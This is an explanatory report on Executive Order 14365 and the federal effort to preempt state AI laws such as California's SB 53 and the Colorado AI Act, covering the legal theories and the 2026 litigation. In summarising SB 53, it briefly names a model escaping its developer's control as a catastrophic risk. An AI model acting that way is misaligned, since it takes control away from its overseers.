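# Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws

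## State AI laws and the failed attempts in Congress to override them in 2025

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to curb state laws on artificial intelligence. It directs federal agencies to sue states over such laws, withhold some federal money from states that have them, and prepare a national standard that would override them. Trump turned to an executive order because Congress had not acted. Republican leaders had tried twice in 2025 to pass a statute that would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, first through the summer's budget bill and then through the annual defense bill, but both attempts failed.

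In the order's official text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump gives three reasons for issuing it: fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, particularly for start-ups; some states push developers to build "ideological bias" into their models; and some state laws regulate interstate commerce beyond the state's borders. He singles out one statute, a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. The White House had attacked California's SB 53, the other law at the center of the dispute, in an earlier draft, but the signed text does not mention it.

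### Preemption

Preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". According to *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, a statute can explicitly override state law, or a court can find that a federal law does so by implication, for instance because nobody could obey both laws.

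Federal agencies can preempt state law too, but only with power that Congress has given them. The Supreme Court held in a 1986 telephone case that an agency "literally has no power to act", let alone to override a state's legislation, until Congress confers that power. *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017), a guide from the advocacy group Better Balance, quotes this passage and also covers executive orders. A president needs either a statute behind the order or one of the office's own constitutional powers, such as the power to run the executive branch. That power covers telling the Justice Department whom to sue, but not canceling a California statute. Anyone who wanted state AI laws gone quickly therefore had good reason to start with Congress.

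### The laws in California and Colorado

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act covers very few companies. It defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

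A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests its models for catastrophic risk and how it reduces that risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a report when it releases a new model and must notify California's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The act also protects employees who report dangers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation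 from a large developer. The act lets each company choose its own thresholds instead of setting a level of safety that models must reach, and the state can punish a company for hiding or ignoring its thresholds.

The Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, dealt with a different problem and reached far more businesses. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan, a home, insurance or medical care. Developers of these systems, and deployers such as employers and banks that use them, would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The act defined that as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait.

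Besides using reasonable care, developers would have had to give deployers documentation of a system's training data, limits and known risks of discrimination, and report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general within 90 days. Deployers would have had to run a risk-management program, assess each system's impact every year, and tell people when AI was helping to make decisions about them. Anyone a deployer turned down would have had the right to be told why, correct wrong data, and appeal, with human review where feasible. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could have been exempt from some of these requirements. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation under Colorado's consumer protection law.

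In the order, Trump objects to the act's use of the word "impact". A hiring tool can apply the same test to everyone and still reject one group more often, and Trump argues that a developer might have to make a model "produce false results" to avoid that. This overstates the act, which required reasonable care, not equal outcomes. Still, accuracy can conflict with equal impact, since an accurate prediction can affect groups differently.

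Colorado businesses also had complaints, mostly about cost. The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators tried to rewrite it in a special session in August 2025, but they could not agree and delayed it to 30 June 2026. They replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect.

### One national rule or fifty

Supporters of a single national rule argue that a developer releases one model to the whole country and cannot easily build a different one for each state. The strictest state's rule therefore tends to apply nationwide, including to people who never voted for the legislators who wrote it. Compliance also costs money, and a start-up has fewer lawyers than Google to handle the work. Technology companies argued that state limits slow American progress and risk ceding ground to Chinese competitors, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2025). S&P Global (2025)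 reported that Trump, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce all backed a moratorium, which would ban states from enforcing AI laws for a set number of years.

The argument about start-ups applies much better to Colorado's law than to California's SB 53. A small company could easily have deployed a high-risk system in Colorado, but hardly any start-up trains a model at the scale SB 53 covers, and one that did would be exempt from the largest duties until its revenue passed $500 million. Neither law was in force at any point in 2025, so critics were predicting harm to competition with China, not describing harm that had already happened.

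The best argument for the states is that Congress had passed no general law on AI and did not look close to passing one. Meanwhile, people were using AI to run scams and make fake explicit images, and landlords were using algorithms to set rents. States had passed laws on all of these, as 36 attorneys general pointed out in a letter summarized in the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*. They argued that broad preemption would leave states unable to respond quickly to new risks. In Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025), New York legislator Alex Bores said, "The question is, is Congress solving the problem or not?" State lawmakers had also worked together to keep their laws somewhat uniform, which somewhat weakens the complaint that they form a patchwork.

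The California Attorney General (2025) also cited the state's 32 of the top 50 AI companies as proof that regulation and innovation can coexist. The figure is decent evidence that California's privacy and consumer laws have not driven the industry away, but it cannot be evidence about SB 53 because that law had not yet taken effect.

Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, a commentary critical of the industry's campaign, concedes that almost everyone would prefer federal regulation to state regulation. Much of the dispute is over whether Congress should override state laws before it writes a federal replacement. If it does, AI companies lose most of their reason to want a replacement. But if the state laws stay in the meantime, companies have to follow rules they consider harmful until Congress acts, which could take a very long time.

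### The ten-year moratorium

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, suggested a moratorium in a 2024 position paper, according to the institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. It was modelled on the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred state and local taxes on internet transactions. In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a version of the moratorium into the budget bill that Trump called "big, beautiful". It would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years, according to Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025). Before the floor vote the drafters exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, the IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US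 Senate* reported. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, largely along party lines (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*).

Senate Republicans were trying to pass the moratorium through reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority but only if its contents concern spending and revenue. A ban on state laws does not obviously concern either, so Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the ban to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a federal grant program of about $42 billion for internet access. Neenan (2025), in *Scalise*, explains that the bill would have added $500 million to BEAD for AI development and denied it to states that regulated AI heavily.

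Cruz and Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's top Democrat, disagreed about how much money was at stake. Cruz maintained that the condition covered only the new $500 million, while Cantwell said it covered all BEAD funding. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she based her argument on two features of the text. The freeze applied to money under "this section", which meant the whole BEAD statute. The Commerce Department would also have gained the power to take back money it had already assigned to a state and reissue it with the AI condition attached. On this reading, Utah, which had AI laws and a $317 million BEAD allocation, could have lost the full allocation without requesting any of the new money.

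Seventeen Republican governors also asked congressional leaders to drop the moratorium, in a 27 June letter led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025). Many of their states had passed AI laws. Forty state attorneys general also opposed the moratorium, as did the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, as Cantwell's side noted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

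Cruz tried to save the measure by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican who worried about its effect on state child safety laws. They agreed on five years instead of ten, with exemptions for certain state laws. The deal collapsed during the long final voting session. Blackburn said there were "problems with the language", while Cruz blamed "outside interests" and said the compromise could have "passed easily", according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt Blackburn's amendment removing the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

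Opponents of the ban have cited the Senate's 99–1 vote ever since, but it overstates their strength. Tillis cast the only vote against removing the provision, so even Cruz voted to remove his own proposal. By then the compromise had collapsed, and the ban's supporters had nothing to lose by voting yes. The vote does show that almost no senator was willing to defend a ten-year ban once it was sure to lose.

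### The defense bill and the leaked draft order

Supporters of preemption next turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense bill, to which members often attach unrelated measures because it nearly always passes. On 17 November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana told Punchbowl News that the House was "looking at" adding preemption to the bill. By then, negotiators were settling the final text. MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* pointed out that both chambers had already passed their own versions without such language. This route was also harder than the budget bill because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans would need Democratic support. *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025) quotes Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, promising, "we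 will block it."

Trump joined in the next day with a social media post that called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and told Congress to put it in the NDAA or pass a separate bill. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, led the push. Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would preempt state rules.

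The sponsors never published a text, and several versions were circulating, so it is unclear exactly what Congress would have voted on. Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025) reported on 21 November that the proposals ranged from language mirroring California's new law, SB 53, to a limited form of preemption, and that everything was still changing. The first would have made something like SB 53 the national rule, while other versions would have blocked state laws and put little in their place.

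In the middle of this, on 19 November, a six-page draft executive order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI ..." leaked. It contained most of the final order's main provisions, including a Justice Department unit to sue states and a threat to their broadband funding. According to the text reproduced in a LessWrong post, *Rumored Trump EO*, the drafters complained of a "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" that California had recently enacted on the "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. The draft did not cite SB 53 by number, but no other California law fits that description. The newsletter Transformer identified the law as SB 53 in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. *Federal Preemption in AI Governance*, by the lobbying firm lawyers Sokler, Hecht and colleagues (2025), says more cautiously that the draft "apparently references"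 SB 53. The drafters also accused "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" of inciting the California and Colorado laws. Trump dropped that accusation and the passage on California from the signed version.

Hendrix (2025) reports in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* that a White House spokesperson called talk of the order "speculation". Critics challenged its legal basis. "The President cannot preempt state laws through an executive order, full stop," said Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology. The draft did not claim that power. Public Citizen's *Legal Analysis of Leaked Draft AI Preemption Executive Order* explains that it would have worked through lawsuits, funding conditions and agency proceedings, and would not by itself have invalidated any state law. Republican leaders in Congress asked Trump to hold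 the order back while they tried to pass a statute, according to a report by The Hill that the blog Spiegelstuff (2025) reposted.

Nearly all of the opposition that had formed in the summer returned. *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation* (Nusca, 2025) quotes posts in which Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called "sneaking it into the defense bill" an insult to voters and Governor Sanders told Congress to "drop the preemption plan now". By December, Sanders's office had softened its tone. Asked about the ban's return, it told Adams (2025), in *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*, that the governor supported Trump's leadership on AI. The 36 attorneys general, from states as far apart politically as Mississippi and Massachusetts, sent their letter on 25 November. MeriTalk reported that more than 280 state lawmakers also objected. Senators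 Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts urged fellow Democrats to vote against the entire defense bill if it contained a moratorium.

The leaders of the Armed Services committees had the most influence because they were writing the final text. Mike Rogers of Alabama, the Republican chair of the House committee, said that unrelated measures go into the NDAA only when the "four corners" of the committees responsible for the subject agree, meaning the senior Republican and senior Democrat in each chamber. They did not agree, and Rogers told Politico, "I'm going to be opposed to that." Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the top Democrat on the Senate committee, called the proposal a giveaway to Big Tech, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. On 1 December, *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025)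 reported that congressional leaders would not let the AI dispute stop the defense bill from passing. The next day Scalise gave up on adding the measure to the NDAA, telling reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit" and that Republicans were looking at other places.

Transformer attributes the defeat to Scalise and Cruz again offering preemption without a meaningful federal standard to replace the state laws. That probably explains most of it. Rogers's objection was more than procedural, because the four corners include two Democrats, and Democrats had no reason to give up state laws for nothing in return. It is unclear whether they would have accepted a version based on SB 53, since Republican leaders never publicly proposed one.

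Negotiators released the final defense bill on Sunday 7 December without a provision to preempt state AI laws. Trump responded within a day in a post quoted by StateScoop: "I will be doing a ONE RULE Executive Order this week." He signed the order that Thursday.

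## What the order says and what legal power it has

The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) assigns tasks to federal agencies but contains no command to any state, company or court. Its nine sections serve a one-sentence policy, which is to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI through "a minimally burdensome national policy framework". Officials have to judge state laws against that policy, and they have a lot of discretion because nearly every law imposes a burden on someone.

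### The tasks and their deadlines

The Attorney General had 30 days, until 10 January 2026, to set up the AI Litigation Task Force, a Justice Department unit whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The task force may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment.

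The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws. The evaluation must identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the order's policy, and laws the department wants to refer to the Task Force. At a minimum, it must identify laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers or deployers to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

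The department had the same 90 days to issue a notice about BEAD, the federal broadband program. Section 5(a) of the order makes states with laws on the onerous list ineligible for non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". These funds are the BEAD money left over after states pay for their approved networks. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) puts the national total at about $21 billion.

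Section 5(b) extends the idea to other grants. Each agency must assess whether it can require states that receive discretionary grants not to pass a conflicting AI law or, if they already have one, to enter a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasts. The order sets no deadline for this review. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year. More than a quarter of that is discretionary, according to *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), an analysis for the legal think tank LawAI.

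The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws, but it doesn't have to adopt one. It has 90 days from when Commerce names the onerous laws, so a delay at Commerce also pushes back the FCC's deadline. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had until 11 March to explain when federal law on deception preempts state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". Trump also told his advisers on AI and on science to draft a legislative recommendation for a national framework that would preempt conflicting state laws, but gave them no deadline.

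### Which state laws are at risk

Colorado's law is the only state law Trump mentions in the order. California's SB 53 is at risk because the order's language on compelled disclosure could cover the safety frameworks and incident reports that SB 53 requires. The law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) lists SB 53 as a likely target, along with a California law on disclosing training data. The leaked draft attacked SB 53, and Bullock thought that Trump's decision to drop that attack reduced the chance of federal action against the law from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

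The order's exceptions for state laws on child safety, data centers and states' own purchase and use of AI appear only in section 8(b), and they limit only what Trump's advisers may propose to Congress. Nothing in the order stops the Task Force from suing over a child safety law, or Commerce from calling one onerous. Summaries of the order nevertheless often describe child safety laws as exempt. ZwillGen, for example, describes them as "explicitly carved out from federal preemption efforts". In *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, published a day after the signing, Jenner & Block lawyers Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025) also found "no explicit promise" that the Attorney General would leave such laws alone.

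The exception may still indicate what the administration intends. Some conservative commentators expect agencies to avoid challenging child safety laws whether or not the order requires it, because doing so would be so unpopular. Bullock doubts that agencies could avoid challenging every law labeled a child safety law. States could rewrite many of the laws the White House most dislikes as child safety laws, and the administration would then have to choose between opposing those laws and keeping its promise to leave child safety laws alone.

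### Why the order voids no state law by itself

The order cannot preempt state law on its own, and Trump does not claim that it does. Even a valid federal law does not remove a conflicting state law automatically. Somebody has to raise the conflict in court, and Ropes & Gray describes four ways to do it. A company can argue preemption as a defense when a state tries to punish it. It can also sue state officials before they act if it faces a credible threat of enforcement. Another state can sue if the law injures it, and so can the United States. Companies have to obey the state law until a judge rules against it.

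The Task Force's main job is to bring suits in the name of the United States. The Justice Department has done this before, such as against Texas and Iowa over immigration laws and against Missouri over a law that declared federal gun rules invalid. In those cases it could cite federal laws that the state laws contradicted. Trump acknowledges in the order that no national AI standard exists yet. Ropes & Gray think courts may therefore look closely at whether the federal government has standing, meaning a concrete enough injury to sue. The lack of federal AI rules also makes it hard to argue that "existing Federal regulations" preempt state laws, and Bullock expects few opportunities to do so.

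Supporters see the order as a response to Congress's failure to do its job. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, in Nextgov/FCW's *Trump plans to sign order preempting state AI laws*, called Congress a "dysfunctional mess" and said the White House would "push the envelope" to see how much it could do alone. Congress's inaction explains why Trump acted, but it does not give him Congress's powers. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a Harvard Law Review essay, notes that the power to bring lawsuits is not a power to make law. To sue a state, the Task Force needs an existing legal rule that the state has broken.

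### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it, even where Congress has passed no law. This rule is called the dormant Commerce Clause. In the order, Trump complains that some states regulate AI beyond their borders.

Andreessen Horowitz set out a fuller version of the argument in September 2025, relying on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). In that case, the Supreme Court held that even a state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The firm argued that state proposals such as New York's RAISE Act, a transparency measure similar to SB 53, are unlikely to make people much safer and so have little benefit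 to justify the burden.

The main obstacle to this argument is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, and most of the farms that had to change were in other states. The pork industry argued that California was in effect regulating farming nationwide. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge and held that effects outside a state do not by themselves make its law unconstitutional. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that "policy choices like these usually belong to the people and their elected representatives".

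Bullock argues that the same reasoning protects state AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz's claim that a safety law will not produce much safety is a policy judgment, and New York's legislators disagreed with it. *Pike* does not help the firm much either, because it involved an Arizona rule that made growers pack their cantaloupes inside the state, which the Court carefully distinguished from safety regulation. Sehgal (2026), in *AI Executive Order Presentation*, slides for Vermont's legislators, also concludes that the clause probably does not stop states from enforcing their AI laws, because the laws do not seem to deliberately discriminate against outsiders. A state that exempted its own AI companies from a burdensome rule would be much easier to sue.

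The Harvard Law Review essay also argues that AI companies can adapt their products to each state, just as websites can now tell which state their users are in. In the 1990s, a federal judge struck down a New York law on online adult material because websites could not tell New Yorkers from other users. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court took account of how much the internet had changed when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites.

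This works well for a hiring tool or a chatbot, which a company can set up differently in Colorado, but less well for SB 53. No developer will train a separate frontier model for California, and a safety framework published there is public everywhere. SB 53 therefore has national effects, but *Ross* allows those, and writing and publishing a document is a small burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

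### Compelled disclosure

The First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. But under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can usually require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. In that case, the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to make lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services warn clients that they might still owe court costs. Courts are stricter when a state makes a company give its views on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California sided with the social media company X against a state law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

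The administration could argue that SB 53 resembles the law in the X case. California makes developers publicly discuss whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which is a matter of judgment on which experts disagree. California's best reply is that it does not tell developers what to conclude. Each company chooses its own thresholds and describes its own tests, and Bullock notes that every frontier developer already publishes such a safety protocol. Incident reports are easier to defend because they go to a state office rather than the public.

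This First Amendment argument is probably the administration's best one against SB 53, because it does not depend on any federal AI law. It might not defeat the whole act, though, since a court could block the duty to publish a safety framework and leave the whistleblower protections in place. If making developers publish risk reports violates the First Amendment, the national disclosure standard that Trump wants the FCC to consider under the order might violate it too.

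### Conditions on federal money

The federal government often attaches conditions to the money it gives states. The leading case is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), in which the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold 5 percent of highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court required such conditions to be clear, relate to the purpose of the money, and leave states a real choice. Congress wrote the condition in *Dole* into a statute, but it never told the Commerce Department to deny states broadband money because of their AI laws.

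Trump tries to connect state AI laws to broadband funding by telling Commerce to explain in its BEAD notice how a fragmented set of those laws threatens broadband construction and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks. The department could also point to its discretion under the BEAD statute. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reports that states may spend leftover money on several listed purposes and on "any use determined necessary" by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs BEAD, to advance the program's goals.

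That wording lets NTIA approve more uses for the money, but it does not obviously let the agency disqualify a state over an unrelated law. Critics in Broadband Breakfast's *Legal Hurdles Await Trump's AI Executive Order* point out that the BEAD statute is about connecting homes and businesses and never mentions AI. Bullock finds it hard to imagine how transparency rules for AI companies could interfere with building broadband networks. He also cites a close precedent from the Transportation Department, which required states to help enforce immigration law as a condition of its grants after Trump ordered agencies to keep federal funds from "sanctuary" jurisdictions. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause.

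States would have a harder time in a BEAD case. Congress exempted NTIA's BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary agency actions. In lawsuits under the BEAD statute, courts must also uphold NTIA's decisions unless there was corruption, fraud or misconduct. A state could argue that a suit accusing NTIA of exceeding its powers does not arise under the statute, but courts accept that reasoning only occasionally. Bullock thinks states would have "at least a decent chance" of winning, but that nobody can be sure.

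The order applies its BEAD condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", so if the BEAD statute allows no AI condition, the order requires none. The phrase also makes the order hard to challenge in court, since Trump has asked only for what is legal. A state would probably have to wait until NTIA denied it money before suing. For other grants, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) expects that whether agencies can impose an AI condition will depend partly on the statute and regulations behind each program. Congress has given agencies much more freedom over some grants than others.

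The threat to withhold BEAD money could work even if it is illegal. Some legislatures may drop an AI bill rather than risk a lawsuit that might hold up their state's money for years. Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, whom Bullock quotes, pointed out during the summer's fight over the moratorium that small conservative states with large rural populations need BEAD money, while California and New York can afford to do without it. The small states are therefore more likely to give in than the states whose laws annoyed the White House most.

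### The FCC's power over AI models

Section 253 of the Communications Act lets the FCC preempt state rules that prohibit a company from providing a telecommunications service. FCC chairman Brendan Carr said in 2025 that the agency was "taking a look" at whether the act also gave it authority over state AI laws.

The FCC probably lacks the authority to regulate AI models. It regulates services such as landline telephones, radio signals and cable television, according to Tech Policy Press. A telecommunications service carries a customer's messages, while an AI model produces new text or images. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks AI fits most naturally as an "information service", which the FCC lacks authority to regulate. The Supreme Court has also made it harder to defend creative readings of old statutes. Judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law, and under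 the "major questions" doctrine an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides something of great economic or political importance.

Using the Communications Act to override state AI laws looks like the weakest legal theory in the order. Even Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly favors preemption, called such an attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility" after studying the precedents.

### How the order could affect SB 53

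Before the administration could use the order to take money from California over SB 53, Commerce would have to publish its evaluation and call the act onerous. NTIA would then have to issue the BEAD notice and apply it to California. Roll Call reported that the notice was still unpublished on 29 September 2026.

California could lose at most about $445 million under the BEAD provision. Its BEAD allocation is about $1.86 billion, and the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution T-17920* (2026) commits $1.415 billion of that to building networks, which section 5(a) does not affect. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the state accepted this construction money in November 2026 while disputing separate federal conditions that affect its net neutrality and telephone rules. The $445 million may shrink, because NTIA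 plans to have states spend some of their leftover money on another round of construction. California could sue for the rest. If it lost, SB 53 would still be in force, and legislators would have to decide whether to repeal it to get the money. Repeal probably would not be worthwhile for a state with a yearly budget of more than $300 billion.

The administration needs a court ruling to block SB 53 itself. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes a referral from Commerce as a necessary step, but the executive order lets the Task Force sue over laws that Commerce has never listed. The Justice Department would have to file a case against California, show that the United States has standing, and persuade a judge that the act violates the Constitution or a federal law. It could ask for a preliminary injunction to stop California from enforcing the act during the case,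 but would have to show that it was likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. California could appeal, and large developers would have to keep publishing their safety frameworks unless a court blocked that duty.

The FCC route would take even longer. Commerce would first have to identify the state laws it considers onerous, and the FCC would then have 90 days to open its proceeding. The FCC would also have to adopt a disclosure standard and convince the courts that it had the power to do so. Even then, the standard would displace SB 53 only where the two conflicted, so a federal rule that closely copied California's might leave most of the act in force.

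## What federal agencies did with the order in 2026

The Justice Department acted on the order sooner than the other agencies. Its two known court filings against state AI laws, in Colorado and Minnesota, were both in lawsuits that Elon Musk's company xAI had started. The Commerce Department missed both of its March deadlines and was still withholding most of the leftover broadband money in September.

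### The AI Litigation Task Force

Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the Task Force to her staff on 9 January 2026, a day before the order's deadline, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. Her memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), takes the unit's mandate and legal grounds almost word for word from the order. She named no state law as a target.

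The Attorney General or a designee chairs the Task Force, and the Associate Attorney General is vice chair. The other members come from the department's senior leadership offices, the Civil Division and the office of the Solicitor General, who argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court. The Attorney General can add others. The members must consult the White House counsel and the president's advisers on AI, science and economic policy about which laws to challenge.

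The department has since set up another AI group, which deals with misconduct by companies rather than with state laws. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reported in November that the group would coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026), working with its Super Intelligence Task Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), announced guidance for prosecutors on judging AI companies' compliance programs.

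### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

On 9 April 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, over the Colorado AI Act, which was then due to take effect on 30 June. The company brought six claims under the First Amendment and the Commerce, Due Process and Equal Protection Clauses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case file, *xAI v. Weiser*. xAI mainly argued that the act would make developers give up objective truth-seeking and promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice.

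The Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff on 24 April. Colorado did not object, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted the request the same day. The department argued that the act violates the Equal Protection Clause. It relied in effect on the order's catch-all for laws that are "otherwise unlawful", rather than on interstate commerce or preemption, the grounds that the order lists first.

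The department had good practical reasons for this choice. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States an unconditional right to join an Equal Protection case if the Attorney General certifies that the case is of general public importance. The acting Attorney General did so, and Domenico cited that right when he let the government in. Joining also made standing less of a problem. Under *Town of Chester v. Laroe Estates* (2017), a party that joins an existing case needs its own standing only if it seeks different relief from the original plaintiff. If the department had filed its own suit against Colorado over interstate commerce, it would have had to show how the act injured the United States.

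It is unclear how much of this was the Task Force's work. The Department of Justice's announcement, *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*, quoted the heads of the department's Civil Rights and Civil Divisions but did not mention the Task Force. Bondi's memo does not list the Civil Rights Division among the Task Force's members, though the memo allows it to be added.

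All sides then asked the court to pause the case, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on 27 April. His reasons were that a pause would save everyone money and harm nobody, and that xAI did not oppose it. He did not consider whether the act was constitutional.

The terms are generous to companies. Even after the pause ends, Weiser may not open an investigation or start any other enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The wording covers violations by anyone, not only xAI. xAI does not have to request the injunction until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for the act or its replacement.

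### The replacement law

Governor Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. xAI and the Justice Department had both challenged SB 24-205, so they will have to revise their complaints to challenge the new law, which Chung's order allows xAI to do.

Chung's order also applies to any replacement enacted in the same legislative session, which appears to include SB 26-189. The new law could therefore be in force for some time before Weiser can enforce it. How long depends on how quickly Colorado finishes its rules and the court decides on the injunction.

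When the Clearinghouse last updated the docket, on 16 November, xAI had not requested its injunction and Colorado had not answered either complaint. The only entry since April was a lawyer's withdrawal in October. No judge has decided whether either Colorado law is constitutional.

The administration can claim some credit for the end of the original act, but how much is unclear. The legislature replaced the act within three weeks of the department joining the case, but legislators had already tried to rewrite it in August 2025, before the order was issued.

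### The Equal Protection argument

*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver et al., 2026) divides the Justice Department's argument into two claims, that the Colorado act made companies discriminate and that it also allowed them to.

The first part is based on the act's coverage of unintended differences in results. A bank that uses AI to assess loans will almost always find some difference between groups of applicants, and it cannot be sure whether a court would rule that difference unlawful. The safest course is to adjust the model until the groups' results match, which may mean treating applicants differently because of their race or sex. In its complaint, the department calls this "demographic calibration" and argues that it would become "the standard for compliance". On this view, Colorado was pushing companies into discrimination that the Constitution forbids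 the state to practice.

Colorado has not yet had to answer this in court, but it has a decent reply. The act required reasonable care, and only against unlawful discrimination. Federal employment law has worked similarly for decades. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could violate the Civil Rights Act by using a test that screened out Black applicants and had no connection to the job, even if the employer meant no harm. Congress wrote that rule into the statute in 1991. An employer can comply by dropping such a test, without setting a quota or scoring anyone differently by race.

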